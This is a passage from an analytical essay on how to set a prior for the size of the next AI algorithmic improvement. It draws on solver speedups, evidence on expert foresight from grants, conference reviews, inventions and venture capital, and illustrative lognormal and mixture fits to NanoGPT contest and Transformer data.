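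The pace of progress was also hard to predict. According to Bixby, people in the mid-1980s generally thought that linear programming software was mature. Its algorithms became about 3,300 times faster from 1988 to 2004, but the standard algorithms hardly improved from 2004 to 2012. A prior based on progress before 1988, or on progress from 1988 to 2004, would have been badly wrong about the period that followed.

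Speedups vary widely between problems, which averages don't show. In an example from Gurobi (2015), a production-planning model took 29.8 days to solve with the 1988 version of CPLEX and 59.1 seconds with the 2003 version on the same machine, a gain of about 43,500x. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from the start and end of that period. Better algorithms made linear programs about 9 times faster to solve on average and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster, but at least one mixed-integer problem took roughly as long as before.

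The figure of 50x covers only problems that the old solvers could finish within a day. They could not solve 149 of the 240 problems in a standard 2017 collection, and the new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those 149. The overall gain therefore depends on how long the old solver is given and how heavily a failure counts. Koch and colleagues show that different choices give gains from 37x to 8,125x on the same collection. Compute-equivalent gain has the same weakness when a new training method produces an ability that the old method has never shown at any scale. The size of the largest gains in a data set may therefore depend largely on an assumption about how the old method would have performed with far more compute.

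## How well the most valuable inventions and papers can be picked in advance

A distribution of past gains gives the chance that some improvement will be very large, but not which one it will be. Someone deciding whether to test a particular idea also has its description and perhaps an expert's opinion. These could narrow the range of gains to expect from it a lot or hardly at all.

Forecasters can judge an idea before anyone does the work, when the paper is finished, or after a few years of citations. They know more at each stage, but a forecast at the last stage comes too late to help anyone choose what to work on.

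### What a correlation means for the tail

Studies of foresight usually report a correlation r between ratings and outcomes. If ratings and the logarithms of outcomes are both normally distributed, knowing an idea's rating multiplies the σ of its log outcome by √(1 − r²). The table shows how much spread remains and where the best 1% of ideas would fall in the ratings.

| Correlation | Spread remaining | Best hundredth found in the top-rated tenth | Best hundredth found in the bottom-rated half |
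|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 15% | 39% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 52% | 7% |

With a correlation of 0.3, picking from the top-rated tenth of ideas triples the chance of getting one of the best, from 1 percent to 3 percent, but more than two-thirds of the best ideas are outside that tenth. The table assumes that ratings are as informative about extreme successes as about ordinary ones, which may not be true.

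### Grant proposals

Panels of scientists score proposals for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research. The scores are percentiles, where 0 is the best. The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the scores of 137,215 grants funded from 1980 to 2008 with the papers they produced. Among grants that the same panel judged in the same year, for applicants with similar records, a score 10 points worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent of their year.

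The relationship was steepest among the best scores. On average, a grant scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more of these top papers than a grant scored near 10, a difference roughly equal to the average grant's total. The scores did not predict which grants would lead to little-cited papers. So the panels do seem to have had some ability to predict which grants would produce top papers, at least among proposals good enough to fund.

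Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variance in citations. Given one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, using the scores to pick the more-cited grant would work only 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17 percent produced no citations at all. Grants scored 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest, but Fang and colleagues suggest that the NIH could reasonably choose among the top fifth at random.

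The two results are compatible. In the restricted data, a difference of ten percentile points corresponded to a difference of about 96 citations, a third of the average for a funded grant. But citations per grant have a standard deviation of 574, so a difference of 96 is almost undetectable when comparing two individual grants. The scores are therefore very useful to a funder with thousands of grants but of very little use for forecasting a single one.

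Part of the 96 may also be an artefact of when the grants were awarded. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while competition for grants grew, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Fang and colleagues couldn't adjust for this, but Li and Agha did by comparing grants from the same year.

### Conference papers and the effect of selection

NeurIPS is one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2014 its organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, compared with about a quarter if they had chosen at random. The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More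 Arbitrary* (2023) reports a similar result, with about half of the list of accepted papers expected to change if the papers had been reviewed again.

Two committees can agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, looked up the papers' citations seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the reviewers' quality score and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

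Selection produces some of this pattern by itself. Accepted papers all have high scores, so the scores vary little and can't account for much of the difference in citations. If r is the correlation among all submissions, the correlation within a group selected by score is

r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the standard deviation of scores in the group divided by the standard deviation among all submissions. For the top quarter of a normal curve u is 0.49, and for the other three-quarters it is 0.73. A correlation of 0.3 among all submissions would therefore become 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. The second figure matches the data. The first is two standard errors above the 0.05 that Cortes and Lawrence found, so selection probably explains some of the weakness at the top but perhaps not all of it.

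Some rejected papers were cited very heavily, and one has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. This isn't surprising, because with a correlation of 0.3 between scores and citations, the best-scored quarter of submissions would contain only about 55 percent of the papers in the top 1 percent by citations.

Reviewers also said whether each paper might have a major impact and how confident they were in their review. For accepted papers, later citations had a correlation of 0.16 with the impact rating and 0.25 with confidence. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers then find easier to use. If so, the best predictor they found depends more on how clearly a paper is written than on the size of its advance.

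### Independent inventors

Citations are an imperfect measure of value, and papers that have already been cited tend to be cited more. Commercial outcomes avoid that problem. The Canadian Innovation Centre charged inventors a small fee to evaluate their ideas before they reached the market. An analyst spent five to seven hours rating each idea on 37 criteria, then gave it an overall grade from A (recommended for development) to E (stop).

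*Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success* (Åstebro and Koehler, 2007) followed up 559 ideas evaluated between 1989 and 1993, of which 60 went on sale.

| Grade | Ideas | Share that reached the market |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 71% |
| B | 38 | 24% |
| C | 82 | 20% |
| D | 341 | 4% |
| E | 70 | 1% |

This is far better than the reviewers of grants or papers did. Some of it may be self-fulfilling, though, because the centre advised inventors with a D or an E to give up. The grades also worked less well later. Of 465 ideas evaluated between 1994 and 2001, 40 reached the market, and only 14 of those had an A, B or C. The analysts had almost stopped giving As by then. They gave only two, and neither idea sold.

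Overall accuracy is misleading here. In *The effectiveness of simple decision heuristics*, Astebro and Elhedhli found that a rule that counts an idea's good and bad features predicted 86 percent of outcomes correctly. In the two samples above, always predicting failure would have been right 89 and 91 percent of the time but would have identified no successes.

Many inventions also lose money after reaching the market. Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, studied 1,091 of the centre's inventions, of which 75 reached the market. Of those 75, 60 percent lost money and six earned annualised returns above 1,400 percent. The median return was 26 percent for marketed inventions graded A or B and −28.5 percent for those graded D. But six inventions with such high returns are too few to show whether the analysts could recognise one in advance.

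### Start-ups

Venture capital firms depend on finding extreme successes. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) estimates that 6 percent of American venture-backed start-ups produced about half of the gross returns, while 55 percent lost money. It also reports that the scores partners at one large, successful firm gave start-ups when they first invested had a correlation of only 0.1 with a logarithmic measure of returns.

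The firm had chosen to fund all of those companies, so selection matters even more than at NeurIPS. Venture capitalists typically consider about 100 companies for each one they fund. If a firm funded the top hundredth by score, u would be 0.31, and a correlation of 0.3 among all candidates would shrink to 0.1 among the funded ones. Real firms don't choose strictly by score, but a correlation of 0.1 still doesn't prove that the partners had little foresight.

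A better test includes the rejected companies. Jang and Kaplan (2025), in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection*, used the records of a Chicago firm that considered 8,815 start-ups between 2015 and 2021, scored 366 and invested in 114. The table shows how much venture capital the companies eventually raised, excluding those the firm rejected because they were outside the Midwest.

| Firm's decision | At least $1 million | At least $10 million | At least $25 million | At least $50 million |
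|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not scored | 24% | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Scored but not funded | 61% | 15% | 5% | 2% |
| Funded | 88% | 32% | 13% | 4% |

The funded companies were about four times as likely as the unscored ones to reach each of the three higher thresholds, although the difference at $50 million was not statistically significant. The firm's judgement therefore did more than screen out hopeless companies. With the same normal curves as before, a correlation of 0.3 predicts that about 12 percent of the funded companies would raise $25 million and 5 percent would raise $50 million, which is close to the actual figures. The firm's money and help may have contributed, but Jang and Kaplan think selection is the more likely explanation, because the firm invested small amounts and gave little operational advice.

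Even so, the firm missed most of the big successes. Of the roughly 5,000 unscored companies, 3 percent, or about 150, raised $25 million, ten times as many as among the firm's own investments. Its scores for the founding team predicted which companies would raise $1 million but not which would raise $10 million or more. Its scores for the product were more useful for predicting larger sums. Funding raised is also a poor guide to the very best investments. One company raised less than $1 million and then sold for almost 70 times what the firm had put in.

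Foresight may depend on the field too. In *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives read short summaries of 537 ventures. They could tell better ventures from worse ones only in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices.

### Forecasts from early citations

Once a paper is out, its first few years of citations are further evidence. Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, used a version of the model described earlier, with cumulative advantage, fitness and fading interest. The number of citations after t days is

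c(t) = m × [e^(λΦ((ln t − μ)/s)) − 1]

where m is fixed at 30, λ is the paper's fitness relative to others, μ sets how soon the citations arrive and s how slowly interest fades. Since Φ approaches 1 as time passes, the eventual total is m(e^λ − 1) and depends only on fitness.

The model was tested on physics papers from the 1960s. Its three parameters were estimated from each paper's first five years of citations and used to predict the paper's total citations at 30 years. The actual total fell within the predicted range for 93.5 percent of papers. Three older models underestimated the totals for more than half of the papers by over two standard deviations.

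That accuracy is weak evidence that the model can forecast the most-cited papers, which are a tiny fraction of the total and could all be among the 6.5 percent it got wrong. Small errors in λ also cause large errors in the forecast. One paper in their data has λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and s = 1.2, which gives 33 citations after two years, 113 after five and 499 eventually. A paper with λ = 3.87, μ = 7.8 and the same s would have 25 after two years and 113 after five, but 1,408 eventually. With only five noisy years of data, it would be hard to tell the two apart.

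Guo and Suo (2014), in *Comment on "Quantifying Long-term Scientific Impact"*, argue that the original paper solves its model's equations incorrectly. If they are right, the formula has a weaker theoretical basis, but it fits the data just as well because its parameters are estimated from the citations themselves.

Early citations correlate with long-term citations for most papers, but Wang and colleagues report that this correlation breaks down for the papers that are eventually cited most. They suggest that the further a discovery departs from current thinking, the longer other scientists take to appreciate it. In an extreme example, citations to Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi's work on random networks took off four decades after publication, when network science emerged as a field. No one could have predicted this from the first five years of citations, and the model can't account for it.

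### Language models as forecasters

Predictions about machine-learning ideas are easy to check because benchmarks give a clear result. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model reads about two ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting past a chatbot's safety training, and predicts which will score higher. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than random guessing, which gets half of the pairs right, even with a tool for finding relevant papers. Both models are now well behind the best ones, so this result is weak evidence about what current models could do.

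Leakage is a problem in such tests, because a model may have read the published results during training. The researchers therefore also tried their own system on new, unpublished projects, and it picked the better idea 63.6 percent of the time. If predictions and outcomes follow normal curves, the share of random pairs ranked correctly is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so 63.6 percent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.41. That would be at least as good as the human experts above, but the tasks are too different for a real comparison.

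*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach on a larger scale, training 8-billion-parameter models on 11,488 pairs of ideas from 724 benchmark leaderboards. Leaderboards leave out most failures, so forecasting leaderboard results differs from choosing among untested ideas.

Neither test measures how well a model can recognise a breakthrough. A prediction counts as correct whether the better idea wins by 0.1 points or by 20, so a model could do well just by spotting the weaker idea in ordinary pairs. A more useful test would have models predict the size of each gain and would score the forecasts for the largest gains separately.

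### Foresight about a single machine-learning idea

A reasonable guess is that a good judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 with outcomes, which barely narrows the range of gains to expect from an idea. Suppose log gains are lognormal with σ = 0.8, as they roughly were within each period of the NanoGPT contest. The 90th percentile is then 7.8 times the 10th. If a judge with a correlation of 0.3 rates an idea one standard deviation above average, the median log gain rises by 27 percent, but the 90th percentile is still 7.1 times the 10th. With a correlation of 0.41, the median rises by 39 percent and the ratio falls to 6.5.

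Foresight helps more with choosing what to test. If one idea in 25 works, a judge whose ratings correlate at 0.3 with outcomes could raise the success rate to about one in ten by testing only the top-rated tenth. But the contestants who reported success rates of around one in 25 were presumably already testing the ideas they liked best. A prior based on their attempts already reflects their foresight, so raising the odds because an idea looks promising would count that foresight twice.

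The data on grants and start-ups suggest that experts can raise the odds of picking a very large success by a factor of perhaps two to four. If one idea in 1,000 is a breakthrough, an expert's favourite might have a one in 250 chance of being one. The favourite will still almost certainly not be a breakthrough, and many of the breakthroughs will come from ideas the expert passed over.

Cheap experiments can make projects worth pursuing even when they will probably fail. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000, so on average it loses $10. Suppose a test gives a good result for one such project in ten, and those projects then have a 10 percent chance of success. Nine in ten of the projects that pass will still fail, but each has an expected profit of $890, so the test is worth running at any price below $89.

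## A prior for the size of the next algorithmic improvement

Expert ratings add little, so a forecast of one improvement's size depends mostly on the prior. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2018 that most of the value of innovation comes from many small advances, and that machine learning is probably no exception. He calls progress "lumpy" when it comes in fewer, larger advances. He cares how common very large lumps are because a team that found one might jump far ahead of its rivals. In *How Different AGI Software*, he writes that big lumps are rare and that most innovation comes from detailed practice.

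In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) takes a Go program as evidence for the opposite view. Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and learned partly from expert games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games. It was superhuman after three days of playing against itself, and it became the strongest version yet. Yudkowsky stresses that its developers discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go and got a better player. He also points out that Go programs went from nowhere near beating a professional to far beyond any human in about two years.

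Hanson replied that computer scientists have long had simple tools that are superhuman at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He thinks broad abilities require complicated combinations of such tools, so one more tool is little evidence either way. A commenter objected that AlphaGo Zero had replaced such a combination with a single tool.

Hanson also compared AlphaGo Zero to a large earthquake, which he says shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how earthquake sizes are distributed. He says two large gains in a row would be stronger evidence. How strongly one gain counts as evidence depends on which distributions we compare. Suppose gains follow a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1x and a tail index of either 1 or 3. A gain of 10x is 33 times as likely under an index of 1, which is strong evidence for the fatter tail. But a gain of 1.1x is 2.5 times as likely under an index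 of 3, so four gains of that size would cancel that evidence. Yudkowsky chose AlphaGo Zero because it was remarkable, so it is weak evidence unless we also count the ordinary improvements from the same years.

Neither of them gives a compute-equivalent gain for AlphaGo Zero. Yudkowsky later wrote that reality had gone further in his direction than he had argued, partly because AI systems improve quickly with more compute. That may be true, but rapid improvement from compute doesn't show that individual algorithms bring large gains.

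They could also both be right, because "lumpy" can mean either that a few steps supply most of the progress or that some single steps are huge. The NanoGPT contest was lumpy only in the first sense, since the largest tenth of steps supplied 57 percent of the progress but no step reached 1.5x. The patent evidence fits Hanson's claim badly if he means that the top few inventions hold little of the value, but better if he means that a single invention is rarely large compared with its whole field.

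A third view is that no outside population of inventions is a good guide to machine learning. Forethought comes close to this view when it suggests that each level of compute makes a different pool of improvements available. If so, even past gains in machine learning may be weak evidence about future ones. This seems a good reason to use a wide prior, but a forecaster who rejects all past cases still needs some other basis for choosing it.

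### Can citations settle the argument?

Hanson argued that because citation distributions look similar in most fields, machine learning's citations should be unusually unequal if its progress is unusually lumpy. He acknowledged that this test would fail if citations depended only on how an advance ranks within its field. The best of a thousand papers would then get the same number of citations whether it brought a 1.5x gain or a 1,000x gain. Hanson considers this unlikely and wants clear evidence that lumpiness varies greatly between fields.

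If citations depended only on rank, citation counts divided by their field's average should have the same distribution in every field. Waltman and colleagues found that these distributions differ somewhat between fields, and that some of the differences persist for years. This counts slightly against a pure rank rule, although citation habits that vary by field could also explain the differences.

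A better test would compare citations with an independent measure of size in each field. Patent values are the closest available measure, and Hanson asked whether they vary by topic. Schankerman's French renewal data imply a σ of about 1.4 for pharmaceuticals and 2.1 for electronics, a wider range than the 1.0 to 1.3 that Radicchi and colleagues found for citations in different sciences. We'd expect this if citations hide differences in lumpiness. But in the model that also included the countries where owners sought protection, the top tenth of patents held almost the same share of total value in both industries. Private value also isn't the same as technical size, so this comparison doesn't settle whether citations hide such differences.

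For training algorithms, a more basic problem is that a paper's single citation count can't be proportional to its compute-equivalent gain at every scale when that gain depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of about 6x from the Transformer in small experiments and estimated 352x by extrapolating to 2023 compute.

### Three illustrative priors

The simplest prior for one improvement's log gain is an exponential distribution. The 76 steps in the NanoGPT contest had a total log gain of 3.48, or an average of 0.046. With that mean, the chance of a gain of at least g is

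g^(−1/0.046)

or about one in 4 million for a 2x gain.

This prior fails even within the contest, where it gives only a 2 percent chance that any of the 76 steps would be as large as the actual best, 1.47x. It fails far more badly outside the contest, where it puts the chance of a gain as large as the Transformer's 352x below one in 10⁵⁵, and the chance of one as large as the 6x from the small experiments at one in 10¹⁷.

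A lognormal fits the contest better. With a median gain of 1.5 percent and σ = 1.5, it matches both the average log gain and the share of the largest tenth. The chance of a gain of at least g is

L(g) = 1 − Φ([ln(ln g) − ln 0.015] / 1.5)

The double logarithm appears because here the log gain, rather than the multiplier, is lognormal.

The third prior mixes common small gains with rare large ones. The small gains follow the same lognormal. The large ones are based on the two scale-dependent changes from 2012 to 2023 that Gundlach and colleagues identified, the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule. Their log gains at 2023 compute were 5.86 and 1.31, which average about 3.6.

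The mixture also needs a ratio of large gains to small ones. Total progress of 22,000x over the period, the estimate by Ho and colleagues, is a log gain of 10.0. The two large changes supplied 7.17 of it, which leaves 2.83 for everything else. If the other improvements averaged 0.046 each, as in the contest, there were about 62 of them. Two improvements in 64, or 3.1 percent, were then large. If large log gains are exponential, the chance of at least g is

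0.969 × L(g) + 0.031 × g^(−1/3.6)

| Prior | At least 2x | At least 10x | At least 352x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 7 × 10²¹ | below 1 in 10⁵⁵ |
| Lognormal | 1 in 190 | 1 in 2,600 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Mixture | 1 in 32 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 160 |

These fits are illustrations, not serious estimates. The lognormal is very sensitive to σ. If we use the σ of about 0.8 found within each period of the contest and the later records' median of 1 percent, the chance of a 2x gain falls from one in 190 to about one in 17 million.

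The mixture depends on only two large cases. If large improvements turn up at random, a count of two is compatible with an average of about 0.4 to 6.3 per period, and the chance of a 10x gain could be from 0.3 to 5 percent. The true figure may be towards the low end, since people study this period partly because the Transformer appeared in it. The contest doesn't contradict the mixture. Under the mixture, the chance of seeing no 2x gain in 76 steps would be about 9 percent, and the contest's rules favour small refinements anyway.

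The last two priors also quantify the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky. Under the lognormal, gains below 1.2x account for 57 percent of all expected progress in log terms and gains of 2x or more for only 14 percent, which is close to Hanson's view. Under the mixture, the rare component accounts for 72 percent of expected progress, even though 97 percent of improvements come from the common one. Someone who observed a few dozen improvements from the mixture could easily see none of the large ones and conclude that Hanson was right.

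Hans Gundlach draws nearly the opposite conclusion from small steps. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, he reports that most records in the contest's track for larger models were modest improvements, and takes this as support for a "great-algorithms" view of progress. Presumably he reasons that if routine steps are this small, a few great algorithms must have produced most of the progress. To decide between these views, a forecaster needs to know the total progress as well as the size of the steps.

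### What counts as one improvement?

All these chances depend on what counts as one improvement. Moving the Transformer's normalisation step gained 1.87x, and Gundlach and colleagues measured another 1.09x from replacing the older type of normalisation with a simpler one. Neither change reaches 2x on its own, but the two counted as one improvement reach 2.04x if their gains multiply.

Splitting records into separate ideas would instead lower the chances of a large gain. If every contest record contained two ideas of equal size, the average small gain would be half as large, and it would take about 124 of them to explain the same progress. The mixture's chances of a 2x and a 10x gain would both roughly halve, to 1.4 and 0.8 percent.

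The Transformer's 352x has a similar problem because it is measured against a generic LSTM of a kind available in 2012. Gundlach and colleagues deliberately left out later LSTM variants, citing evidence that many brought little benefit, but any real gains from those variants would make the single step from LSTM to Transformer smaller.

Some improvements have no obvious size. A commenter on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many of the advances behind it produced no explosion on their own, but together they raised the yield from zero to 22 kilotons. If we measure only the yield, we attribute the whole increase to the last advance, and its log gain is infinite.

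The measured gain from distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, depends on whether the larger model's training compute is counted. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. For a developer who already has the large model, that is a gain of more than 30x. A developer starting from nothing has to train both models, which takes about 3 percent more compute than training the large one alone.

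Even a bug fix can be hard to classify. METR (2026) reports that Station, an AI system credited with one of the NanoGPT records, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Such discoveries should count in a prior for the next speedup but not in one for the next new idea.

### The smallest gain counted

No list includes every tiny improvement, and the cutoff for inclusion has a large effect on the estimated chance of a big one. The table gives the chance that an improvement reaches 2x or 10x, given that it is above the cutoff.

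| Smallest gain counted | Lognormal, 2x | Lognormal, 10x | Mixture, 2x | Mixture, 10x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.5% | 0.04% | 3% | 1.7% |
| 1.05x | 2.4% | 0.2% | 13% | 7% |
| 1.2x | 11% | 0.8% | 41% | 22% |

Raising the cutoff from zero to 1.2x makes a 10x gain 13 times as likely under the mixture and about 20 times as likely under the lognormal. This is because the higher cutoff excludes small improvements, so the same number of large ones makes up a greater share of the total.

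The last row compares most directly with Amodei's remark that companies find gains of about 1.2x, 2x and 10x. If each size of gain supplies a third of the progress in log terms, the frequencies are inversely proportional to the log gains, so 75 percent of the improvements are 1.2x, 20 percent are 2x and 6 percent are 10x. At his guess of 4x total progress a year, a company would find a 10x improvement about once every five years. This is only one way to read his remark, but the result falls between the lognormal and the mixture. It also suggests that 22 percent is too high for improvements as companies count them.

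### Compute scale

The scale of compute we assume mainly affects the chance of very large gains. The mixture's component for large gains describes training runs at the 2023 level of compute. If we instead set its mean to 1.8, the Transformer's log gain in the small experiments, and keep everything else the same, the chance of a 10x gain falls from 1.7 to 0.9 percent, while the chance of a 2x gain barely changes.

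But a forecaster can't assume that gains will be larger at today's scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps when compute is limited but hurts when there is enough of it. Forethought also points out that a delay can change the size of a discovery. An algorithm that would gain 3x if found today might gain 100x if found years later, when training runs are much larger.

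The question therefore makes more sense if it specifies a level of compute. For example, how much will the next change that developers adopt reduce the compute needed to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations?

### Failed attempts

All three priors describe improvements that worked, so the chances for an untested idea must be lower. If one idea in 25 works, as some NanoGPT contestants' accounts suggest, the mixture gives an untested idea about a one in 800 chance of a 2x gain and a one in 1,500 chance of a 10x gain. This assumes that potentially large ideas fail as often as small ones. The large ones may well fail more often, because they tend to depart further from methods that already work.

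An attempt is as hard to define as an improvement. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that spent two weeks on a version of the contest in which entrants mainly change the optimiser and its settings. They made about 10,000 training runs and cut the number of steps needed from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930, a 2 percent reduction. If each run counts as an attempt, the success rate is far below one in 25. But many runs must have been small variations on the same idea, so the success rate per run is a misleading estimate of the success rate per idea.

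An algorithm can also be wrongly recorded as a failure. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm could make small models worse and large models better. A researcher who tests such an algorithm only on a small model will record a failure, and the algorithm will never appear in a data set of improvements. The historical record would then understate the number of large gains available, though knowing this doesn't help anyone identify them.

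### What to take from patents and citations

Data on patents and citations help in choosing between the three forms. In almost every data set, a few cases hold a large share of the total, so a prior that makes large gains practically impossible, like the exponential fitted to the contest, is suspect. These data also give good reason to avoid averages. The large component of the mixture corresponds to multipliers with a tail index of 1/3.6, or 0.28, so the expected multiplier is infinite. That infinite value results from the exponential form and two data points, and no real improvement can save more compute than the old method needed.

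Patent and citation data can't supply the numbers for this prior. Suppose we kept the lognormal's median of 1.5 percent but replaced its σ with 2.46, the value for the German patents. The chance of a 2x gain would rise from 0.5 to 6 percent, and the chance of seeing none in 76 contest steps would be only about 1 percent. The chance of a 10x gain would be 2 percent, close to the mixture's 1.7 percent, but only by coincidence. Patent σ also reflects market size and errors in owners' answers, and citation σ has no known conversion into log gain. A tail index from either source would have the same problems.

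If we count every improvement that developers adopt, however small, a reasonable estimate is that each has very roughly a 1 to 3 percent chance of reaching a 2x gain at 2023 compute, and a 0.1 to 2 percent chance of reaching 10x. The upper ends come from the mixture, and the lower ends allow for the possibility that the Transformer was a lucky find unlikely to be repeated soon. Measuring the gains from a few hundred adopted changes, at several scales and against the same baseline, would narrow these ranges more than collecting more patent data.
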